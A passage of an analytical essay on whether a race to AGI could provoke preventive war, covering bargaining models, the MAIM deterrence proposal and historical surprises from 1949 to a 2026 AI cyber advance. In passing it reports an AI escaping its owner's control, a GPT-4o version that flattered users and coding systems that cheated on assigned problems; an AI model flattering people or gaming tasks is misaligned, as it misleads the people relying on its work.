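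The same assumptions make it more likely that the winner would lose control of its AI, since a jump fast enough to give a decisive advantage is also the hardest to control. An AI able to overpower a rival's armed forces would be just as serious a threat to its owner if it escaped. Even if the AI remained under control, the people in charge of it would gain enormous power at home, and the programme's speed and secrecy would have shielded it from public debate.

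This argument is strong against people who want to race because they think AGI would bring total dominance. It is weaker against those who expect large but limited benefits, because a country could still want to reach AGI first while its rival would have much less reason to start a war over it. The argument about secrecy also assumes a large project. A breakthrough that ran in existing commercial data centres might stay hidden until it was too late for a rival to interfere, though no government could plan on making one.

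Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, because countries would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They think inspections could provide the necessary trust, since a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the military and civilian uses of AI in general are deeply integrated and often technically identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. In 2026, the laboratories that build the most capable systems also sell AI to ordinary customers, which favours Vaynman and Volpe's view.

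### Whether a faster race would be safer

Two other chapters of that collection reach opposite conclusions about speed. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. She builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which a country that tries to protect itself makes others feel less safe. If a government can't tell whether a rival's new capability is for attack or defence, it assumes the worst and responds in kind. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

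Kreps concludes that it might be safer to reach AGI quickly, provided that the main governments can see each other's progress. She also thinks that AGI itself could help to prevent wars. It could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or trace the economic effects of sanctions. Governments that used similar simulations would be less likely to misread each other. This last part is speculative. It requires leaders to trust the forecasts in a crisis, and Kreps acknowledges that AI can make errors that compound from one step of a decision to the next.

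Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a close race cut corners. He notes that leading developers once held new models back for many months before release, but now typically give outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may each relax their safeguards if others do. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the acceleration, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and companies sold coding systems that sometimes cheated on the problems people gave them.

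He also worries that rapid change could leave governments too little time to work out how to live with each other's AI. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, while the balance in AI could shift within weeks. Automated military systems might start and escalate a war before anyone understood what was happening.

Part of this disagreement is about dates. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable task on a computer better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The same race could therefore seem fast to Kreps and slow to Brundage. If Brundage is right, there is no long period of ambiguity left to shorten.

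The rest depends on how quickly the danger of war accumulates compared with how quickly safety research succeeds. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of war through miscalculation each year before AGI. Suppose also, as Tan does, that the chance of a safe AGI after t years of safety research is 1 − exp(−λt), where a higher λ means faster research. The numbers below are invented.

| | AGI after 5 years | AGI after 25 years |
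|---|---|---|
| No war beforehand | 90% | 60% |
| AGI is safe, if safety research is slow (λ = 0.1) | 39% | 92% |
| No war and safe AGI, with slow research | 36% | 55% |
| AGI is safe, if safety research is fast (λ = 0.5) | 92% | almost 100% |
| No war and safe AGI, with fast research | 83% | 60% |

Kreps's conclusion holds if safety research is fast, and Brundage's if it is slow. The table's assumption that hurrying does not make each year more dangerous favors Kreps's conclusion. If a faster race raised the yearly chance of war from 2 to 10 percent, five years of it would carry about the same risk of war as 25 years at the slower pace.

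The formal models give some support to Kreps's argument about visibility. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that countries usually take fewer risks when they know each other's capabilities, and in the example based on Kim and Poggi's model, suspicion grows while progress stays hidden. But neither model includes the misunderstandings about intentions that worry Kreps most. Both models are about how much care developers take, so they are better evidence about accidents than about wars.

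Other results support Brundage. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes the fewest precautions when it knows a rival is close behind. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a country that knows its rival is years away can be careful. Near the end, a lagging country could learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and it might then deploy an unsafe system in desperation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that the lagging country's choice depends on how hostile the countries are. A country that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a very hostile country close behind may take the risk.

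The hardest problem for Kreps is that a fast race may not be visible. Her argument assumes that governments can follow rivals through signs such as published test results and the scale of their computing power. She acknowledges that a country which opens up while its rival does not could be at a disadvantage. Kim and Poggi's result suggests that this problem would be common, because a larger prize makes concealment more attractive. A race that governments considered decisive would probably be both fast and secret, the combination that Kreps and Brundage should both fear most.

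Kreps mainly wants governments to see what a rival's AI can do, while Brundage wants inspectors to check whether developers meet common standards of safety and security. Judging by the models, information about safety may be more useful. A country can take more risks when it learns that a rival is almost as capable, but proof that the rival is just as careful would remove the saviour premium.

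## Why a sudden shift in power can provoke attack

A government that fears losing the race to AGI can speed up its own programme or attack its rival's. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, not to forestall an imminent assault. According to the main explanation for such attacks, they can happen even when neither government is aggressive or wrong about the other.

### A promise the stronger side would break

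War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries would each win a war half the time, and each would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. Each expects 40 percent from a war, so both would do better with an even split. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. The governments may hide or exaggerate their strength, and so disagree about what each could get by fighting. Or they may agree about everything, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep to the settlement. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

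Preventive war is an example of a commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger would like to promise not to use its future strength, since this might prevent an attack today. But no court can enforce the promise, and once the country is stronger it will have good reason to demand more. Its rival knows this, and may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, where a more aggressive Russian policy could have endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy, so Russia would have pursued one. This made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though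 Fearon does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

In Fearon's account, a declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. The United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 partly to prevent Iraq from gaining enough control over the world's oil to dictate terms, not because it expected Iraqi troops in America. Similarly, a country could be confident that its nuclear weapons would deter an invasion by a rival with AGI and still fear what that rival would demand over trade, technology or Taiwan.

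Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism explains several other conflicts, including some coups and long civil wars. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power leaves the weaker side unable to offer enough to prevent a fight. The mechanism also explains why an advantage from striking first is dangerous. A country that waits becomes weaker because its rival can then strike first. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the stakes by fighting. Each country then expects 55 percent of the stakes from attacking first, and no settlement can give both of them that much. A cyber weapon that works only until the victim repairs its software could create such an advantage. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause wars alone, but they leave fewer settlements that both sides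 would keep.

### The condition for an attack

A simple version of Powell's model shows when a declining country would attack. Each year, two countries divide something worth 1, such as territory and influence. The rising country would win a war with probability p1 this year and p2 from next year onwards. The winner takes everything for good, so a war also ends the shift in power. Fighting loses the declining country a share cD of the stakes every year, and the rising country a share cR. Each year counts for d times as much as the previous one. All the values below are averages over the whole future, weighted in this way.

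If the declining country attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p1, so it expects

1 − p1 − cD

If it waits, the most that the rising country can offer is everything this year. From next year, the rising country could get p2 − cR by fighting, so it will not accept less than that. At most 1 − p2 + cR is then left for the declining country. This year has a weight of 1 − d in the average and all later years together have a weight of d, so waiting is worth at most

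(1 − d) + d(1 − p2 + cR) = 1 − d·p2 + d·cR

The declining country attacks if war is worth more than this, which means that

d·p2 − p1 > cD + d·cR

The left side grows with the size of the shift, and the right side grows with the costs of war. If p1 is 0.5, p2 is 0.95, d is 0.9, and each side's cost is 0.1, the left side is 0.355 and the right side is 0.19, so the declining country attacks. It expects 0.4 from war and at most 0.235 from peace, even if its rival gives it everything in the first year.

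Now suppose the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which raises cD to 0.6. The right side rises to 0.69, so the declining country does not attack. It would expect −0.1 from a war, which is worse than even a very bad peace.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China. The model assumes that both governments know all the values, that power shifts in a single step, and that a war settles everything permanently. Changing the last two assumptions changes the result.

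Slower shifts are less dangerous. If the same shift took three years and the rival gave up everything in the meantime, peace would be worth 0.38 to the declining country, slightly less than war. If it took four years, peace would be worth 0.44, and the declining country would have no reason to attack. A breakthrough that takes many years to affect military power would leave much more room for a deal than one that takes months.

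An attack might also fail to stop the shift. Bombs can destroy data centres, but researchers would still remember a new training method, and copies of its code would survive. If the shift happens anyway, the declining country gets 0.15 a year but loses 0.1 to the war, which leaves 0.05. In the example with no nuclear retaliation, an attack is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 53 percent chance of stopping the shift. Attacks are therefore less attractive against a breakthrough in ideas than against one that depends on a few enormous facilities.

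The model is more optimistic about peace than Fearon's in one respect, because it assumes that the rising country offers as much as it can. In Fearon's model, the rising country sets the terms, and after the shift it would demand as much as the other side would tolerate. The declining country in the example would then get nothing after the first year, so peace would be worth only 0.1 to it.

### Attacking on suspicion

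A government that fears a secret breakthrough would not know whether a shift in power was coming. Suppose it puts the chance of a shift at q. Without a shift, the rival's chance of winning a war stays at 0.5, and waiting is worth up to 0.64. With a shift, waiting is worth up to 0.235, as before. On average, waiting is worth up to 0.64 − 0.405q. War is worth 0.4, so attacking is better than waiting if q is above about 59 percent.

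This calculation assumes a generous offer that a rival hiding a breakthrough would probably not make, because it would reveal the secret. A rival that had found nothing would see no reason to make it. If the two countries instead split everything equally until the truth comes out, and a rival with a breakthrough then takes everything, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.45q, and attacking is the better choice when q is above 22 percent. The table shows how both thresholds change with the declining country's cost of war.

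| Cost of war to the declining country | Attack pays above, if the rival concedes all it can | Attack pays above, if the rival concedes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 44% |
| 0.3 | Never | 67% |
| 0.6 | Never | Never |

In the earlier example, one alarm raised the chance that a rival was close to AGI from 2 to 12.5 percent, and two independent alarms raised it to 50 percent. At a cost of 0.1, two alarms would be enough for a government to attack a rival that concedes nothing. Half of those attacks would hit a country that was not close to AGI. The government would still have acted rationally, given the evidence it had.

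In 2003, an American-led coalition invaded Iraq partly on the suspicion that it had stockpiles of weapons, which the invaders never found. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain why such attacks can happen. If a country can see perfectly whether its rival is arming, the threat of a preventive war deters the rival from arming, and there is peace. If the rival can arm in secret, it may be tempted to shift the balance of power before anyone can stop it. The first country knows this, and may strike without conclusive evidence.

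The same invented numbers show both results. Suppose a secret programme costs the rival 0.05. If its opponent detects the programme, the opponent attacks and the rival gets 0.4 from the war. If the programme goes undetected, the rival eventually takes everything, which is worth 0.95 on average. Without a programme, the rival keeps half, or 0.5. The rival therefore gains from starting a programme if the chance of detection is below about 73 percent. If the chance is higher, the rival does not start one, so its opponent has nothing to attack. If it is lower, the opponent can work out that the rival gains by starting, so finding no evidence of a programme is only slightly reassuring.

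AGI may not fully fit this account, because Debs and Monteiro study decisions to arm. Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power, and that most come from military investment. A government chooses its military investments, so the threat of attack can deter it from making them. An unexpected discovery at a private company is more like growth, since the government may not have chosen it or even known about it. The threat of attack could hardly deter such a discovery, though it could still deter the government from turning it into weapons if outsiders could see it doing so.

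### How much warning is most dangerous

No country can prevent a breakthrough that comes as a complete surprise. In the example, once the rival's chance of winning has risen to 95 percent, the other country's expected payoff from a war is −0.05, so it would do better to accept any terms. A breakthrough that is secret and quick to use is therefore unlikely to cause a preventive war. Suspicion and partial warning are more likely to provoke one because they come while an attack might still work, and a false suspicion is as dangerous as a correct one.

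The risk of attack depends on whether the shift in power, rather than the discovery, takes rivals by surprise. If a company unexpectedly announced AGI but its government needed two years to turn the system into military strength, every rival would know that a shift was coming while it could still fight. In this example, two years is too short to reach a deal but possibly long enough to attack. Even an unexpected breakthrough could therefore give rivals far too much warning. Secrecy would protect the leader during those two years only if it held.

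More information doesn't always calm a rival either. Powell points out that some wars begin when uncertainty ends. During the 1930s, Britain did not know how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions partly in the hope that he would be satisfied. It fought after it grew more confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. Likewise, a government that only suspects a breakthrough may wait for better intelligence, then decide to attack because of what it learns. Monitoring is most likely to keep the peace if it starts before anyone has made a breakthrough, when the prospect of being found out can still influence governments' decisions.

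The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It concludes that hidden information and commitment problems both create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and it considers commitment problems the greater danger. A secret breakthrough makes the two hard to separate, because hidden information keeps a government from knowing whether it has a commitment problem.

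### Perception and reality

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND's Karl Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the speed of progress and the actual consequences of AGI than on what decision-makers believe about them. Even if Fearon is right that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, war could still break out if the leaders of a lagging country did not believe it. In the model, governments act on the value of p2 they expect, because none has seen the actual value.

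Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant route from the AGI race to war. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins against data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves or the people who build them. A country that already had AGI might also attack to keep its rivals from catching up, although the usual story has the lagging country attacking the leader.

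The method of attack affects how easily a rival can deter it. Nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but the victim of a subtle cyber attack might never learn who was responsible, or might mistake it for an ordinary malfunction. Threats of retaliation do much less to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Mueller also observes that if an attack has almost no downside for the attacker, there is little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. The thresholds in the table are consistent with this, since an attack with less downside is worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion. But such attacks usually achieve less than a war would, so the table probably makes them look too attractive.

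He groups the ways to avert an attack into three strategies. A country can protect its AI by hiding it, hardening it or spreading it over many sites, so that attacks seem likely to fail. This is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever is still unprotected. The country might also strike the attacker's forces first, but that risks starting the war it wants to avoid.

A country can instead threaten to retaliate. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return might not deter it, because a country that is losing the race could gladly accept damage to both sides. A threat of something much worse would be credible as a response to a massive missile strike, but less so as a response to minor sabotage. An explicit red line can make a threat more credible, but the attacker then knows how far it can safely go.

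Finally, a country can make peace more attractive by sharing technology, allowing inspections or deliberately leaving its AI vulnerable. This addresses the commitment problem most directly. Fearon similarly argues that rising powers may avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of their new strength. But a promise to share AGI later has the same weakness as any other promise by a country growing stronger. Sharing works better if it happens before the shift and the recipient can keep what it gets.

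Mueller notes that these strategies conflict. A country can't protect itself well and also reassure rivals by staying vulnerable, and openness that calms a rival can also help it choose targets. He recommends measures that help with one strategy without harming the others, such as better ways to trace covert attacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. The American government has limited control over this, because companies attract investors by making the largest claims. Beijing could read those claims as a warning.

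### Reasons to expect restraint

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyber attacks would be enough. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

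The nuclear argument is the strongest of these, and it matches the example in which retaliation raises the cost of war to 0.6. The protection offered by disbelief is weaker, since it could disappear when it is most needed. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he believes the stakes are real. They also think a country might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

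An AGI breakthrough could lead to a war over Taiwan even if the war did not begin as an attack on AGI. A government that expected to be much weaker in three years might be less willing to back down in a crisis today, as Germany was in 1914. Historians might disagree about whether AI had caused the war.

Mueller suggests that China might also hold back because it is content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, believing that China would make better use of it. China would then rather spy on American laboratories than destroy them. This fits China's present position, since its companies gain a great deal from imitation, but it would be much less plausible after a secret breakthrough that China could not copy. Mazarr similarly reports that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, though he accepts that a single clear threshold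 could change this.

Other research suggests that the commitment problem is less severe than the simple model implies. In an Emory University dissertation, Fuerst argues that people overrate the danger of power shifts, because rising states have strong incentives to reassure declining ones and often do so effectively. *Hedging for Better Bets* models two countries that are unsure whether their interests conflict. If the declining country responds with limited containment instead of war, the rising country gains less from pretending to be friendly, so its cooperation becomes better evidence of its intentions. This evidence can avert a preventive war even when the shift is large.

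Both arguments are good reasons not to treat the formula as a prediction. China's economy has grown enormously since the 1980s, and the United States has not attacked it. But reassurance takes time, and a sudden breakthrough might leave very little. A rival has to see a pattern of cooperation and decide what it means, while a country that has just gained a great advantage may not yet know how it wants to use it. The model in *Hedging for Better Bets* also allows for preventive war when a declining country knows that the rising one's goals are incompatible with its own. Washington and Beijing may believe this about each other's goals for Taiwan.

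### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If fear of a rival's AGI could lead to an attack, governments might try to deter bids for dominance by threatening to attack. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) models on mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred both sides in the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now heads AI at Meta.

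Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's bid for superintelligence threatens every other country whether it succeeds or fails. If the country loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert operations to spoil training runs and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, all of them should be deterred from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and recommend that states use espionage and sabotage to detect and deter such projects. They say the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy, but that keeping it stable could require care.

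MAIM is close to the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro, where each country can see what the other is doing and the threat of attack prevents a dangerous programme from starting. Its success would depend largely on how much governments can see of each other's programmes. Mazarr quotes an essay in which he and two RAND colleagues argued that it will be very hard to know when a rival's AI has reached the critical moment. They wrote that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

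This objection is hard to answer if progress is gradual. Suppose an AI system does 40 percent of a rival's AI research this year and will probably do 60 percent next year. An attack at 40 percent would start a war over something that might never become decisive, and an attack at 60 percent might come too late. Governments could agree on a limit in advance, but they would have to check compliance inside each other's laboratories. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem because a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

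In the original proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centres and clearly communicated escalation ladders, which are known sequences of increasingly severe responses. A ladder would help because a government could begin with a minor disruption instead of a war, and a mistake at that level would do less damage. They also recommend building AI infrastructure far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people.

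These measures would make errors less harmful, but they could also make them more common. A government that would never bomb a rival on a 15 percent suspicion might well corrupt one of the rival's training runs. The rival might respond in kind, or suspect sabotage whenever a training run failed for ordinary reasons. Transparency into data centres could also fail to reveal a new method running on existing chips.

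Critics at RAND also doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a country which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the attack. If that is right, MAIM might encourage governments to work faster and in secret, though it is meant to slow them down. He also objects to comparing MAIM with Cold War nuclear deterrence, which worked because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

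Better security could make this worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, rivals would lose these milder options and deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet every laboratory has good reasons to improve its security, including the risk of theft by spies and criminals, and few governments would ask it to stop in order to reassure a rival.

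Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, gather better intelligence about it, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies and AI systems harder to damage. He admits that the promises alone would not be enough, since neither country trusts the other much. The other measures are meant to reduce the need for trust. In the model's terms, they lower p2, the power that a rival could gain from a breakthrough, and make an attack less likely to succeed.

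The choice between these proposals depends heavily on how suddenly AGI arrives. If it comes as gradually as Mazarr expects, no country will at any point be able to dominate the others, and under MAIM countries would be threatening war to prevent something that will not happen. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about a sudden bid for dominance, and promises of restraint would offer little reassurance against that.

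MAIM is poorly suited to an unexpected breakthrough, though, even if AGI does arrive suddenly. It works best against a deliberate project that needs years of construction in a few identifiable places. A company that found a much better method for its existing chips would not have announced a bid for AGI, and its rivals would have had nothing unusual to sabotage. Once they learned of the discovery, their targets would be ordinary commercial data centres, many of them serving millions of customers. Destroying some of these might slow the company down, but it would still know the method.

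## How governments have reacted to technological surprise, in history and in exercises

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead can attack, bargain or speed up its own programme. The United States has been surprised in this way several times since 1945 and has nearly always chosen to speed up. People who play American officials in exercises about AGI are often more willing to consider sabotage.

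### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

American officials knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but they overestimated how long it would take. The CIA thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely one. It repeated both dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August.

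The US Air Force had already found evidence of the Soviet explosion. It had recently begun flying aircraft with paper filters that caught radioactive dust, and on 3 September one aircraft picked up unusual radioactivity on a flight from Japan to Alaska. Chemists identified the products of nuclear fission in later samples and worked out roughly when the explosion had happened. President Truman announced it on 23 September, before Moscow had said anything. The filters worked regardless of what analysts expected, so Washington learned of the explosion within a few weeks even though its forecast was wrong by almost four years.

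Truman's advisers then argued over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build such a weapon, heard that it could, and on 31 January 1950 ordered the work to go ahead. Nobody had a workable design until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one the following year.

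The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some of the same fuel, but it did not test a true two-stage weapon until November 1955. The American lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. People could similarly disagree about what counts as AGI, and therefore about how far ahead a country is.

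The United States also had a chance to attack while it was still far ahead. It had about 200 atomic bombs in 1949, and the Soviet Union had barely begun to make them. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. NSC-68, the government's secret strategy paper of April 1950, had already rejected a preventive war. It argued that atomic bombs alone would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

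### Sputnik and the missile gap

Sputnik surprised the American public much more than the American government. Both countries had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites, and American intelligence estimated in early 1957 that the Soviet Union could do so that year. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October. Amateurs around the world could pick up its radio signal, so detecting it didn't require spies. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, while the satellite the United States was preparing weighed about 1.5 kilograms. A rocket that could put a satellite that heavy into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and the Soviet Union had announced a successful long-range missile test in August.

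President Eisenhower tried, with limited success, to calm the public, partly because secret photographs from U-2 spy planes had given him a better idea of Soviet strength than his critics had. Within a year Washington had set up the defence research agency ARPA and the space agency NASA, and Congress had passed a large programme of support for science and language teaching. A panel Eisenhower had appointed before Sputnik recommended tens of billions of dollars in extra spending on missiles and fallout shelters, but he rejected most of it.

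Americans made a more serious mistake after Sputnik's launch, which led them to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles. Official estimates in the late 1950s projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so nobody could prove him wrong. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

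By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the official estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, yet it continued its build-up and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A government could make a similar error after a spectacular demonstration of AI if it took one visible skill as proof of a much larger hidden programme.

### DeepSeek's R1

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and many people in Washington expected this to keep Chinese companies well behind. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell a week later. No agency had to detect the advance, because DeepSeek had published both the model and a paper about it. The warning had been public since December, when DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, along with the cost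 estimate that later alarmed investors.

DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3 cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The estimate was reasonable for that run, but it left out salaries and earlier experiments, and many people compared it with the whole budgets of American companies. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training that produced R1 at $294,000.

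Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that month that V3's cost was on trend. Comparable American models were 9 to 12 months older and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If one of them had cost $30 million, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model would have cost between $10 million and $13 million by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei also thought V3 was weaker than those models, by the equivalent of about a factor of two in computing power. That halves the expected cost to between $5 million and $6.6 million, a range that includes DeepSeek's figure.

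Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, and the factor of two is a loose estimate. Without that factor, V3 would have cost about half what the trend implied, equivalent to six to nine months of progress. V3's cost was therefore either on trend or moderately ahead of it.

President Trump called the release of DeepSeek's R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, banned DeepSeek's products from official devices. In Washington, some thought R1 proved that export controls had failed, while Amodei and others wanted to tighten them. The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again.

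The Chinese government responded by embracing DeepSeek, a start-up that had grown with little public attention from the state, as a matter of national prestige. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, and in February he and other business leaders met Xi Jinping.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an American company, Anthropic, made a surprising advance in turning software flaws into working attacks, a skill with obvious military uses. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while the new model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 181 times. Anthropic said it had not trained the new model specifically for this, and that the skill had come with general improvements in coding and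 reasoning.

The public first heard of the model in late March, when Fortune reported on draft documents that Anthropic had accidentally left accessible online. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not make it generally available. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

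The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking tasks and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded one. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that researchers now need tests with active defenders, because simpler settings have become too easy for AI. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

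Anthropic gave the model to a few dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws before other developers had similar systems. It had also briefed American officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the chief executives of the largest American banks to discuss the danger, and financial authorities in Britain and Canada held similar talks. These responses to a breakthrough by a company at home or in an allied country were defensive and began within days.

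Chinese organisations had no early access, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025. They could still benefit from the repairs, because much of the software is used worldwide, but a published repair also helps attackers find the flaw in systems that nobody has updated. Beijing's response is harder to judge than Washington's, because outsiders would have seen very little if it had checked its networks or sped up a secret programme of its own.

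### Whether surprise caused the build-ups

In each of these cases, at least some of what followed was already in preparation.

| Surprise | Already under way or planned | Decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, 1949 | Hydrogen bomb research since 1942; a review of plans to make more atomic bombs | More bomb production, approved in October 1949; the hydrogen bomb order |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Atlas missile, a top priority since 1955; Polaris submarine missile, since 1956 | Approval of Minuteman; NASA; federal money for science teaching |
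| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Microsoft's plan, announced on 3 January, to spend $80 billion on data centres in a year | Bans on official devices; changes to rules on chip exports |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Government testing of new models in Britain and the United States | Early access for defenders; talks with banks |

None of these cases provides a clear example of a large programme that nobody had proposed before the surprise, which would be the best evidence that surprise can cause a build-up by itself. Truman had ordered the review of bomb production in July 1949, a month before the Soviet test. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1 came out, which was too soon for R1 to have caused it.

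Surprise did help supporters of existing plans win arguments that officials were already having. Congress had rejected or stalled proposals for federal aid to education for years before Sputnik. Oppenheimer's committee might well have prevailed in 1949 if the Soviet Union had still seemed four years from a bomb.

Governments often increased spending substantially only after a second shock. Truman ordered the review that became NSC-68 on the same day he approved work on the hydrogen bomb, but he continued to plan for defence spending of around $13 billion a year. Then North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and by 1953 spending had roughly quadrupled. The war was the main reason the money became available, though much of what it bought was a response to the Soviet atomic test. The American nuclear arsenal grew from about 200 weapons in 1949 to more than 1,000 in 1953.

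The Soviet reaction to Hiroshima is probably the closest precedent for how a rival would respond to a real breakthrough. Stalin's spies had told him about the American project, and he had kept a small programme going since the middle of the war, but he did not grasp how much the bomb mattered until it was used. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he put the security chief Lavrentiy Beria in charge of an enormous crash effort, which produced a bomb in four years. His government neither attacked nor gave in to American demands. The United States got rather little from its monopoly and could not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948.

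### RAND's crisis exercises

Researchers can put many groups through the same invented crisis, whereas the events of 1949 happened only once, under one president. RAND has run such exercises most often. RAND's Rich Girven reports that it ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. Participants spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours playing them.

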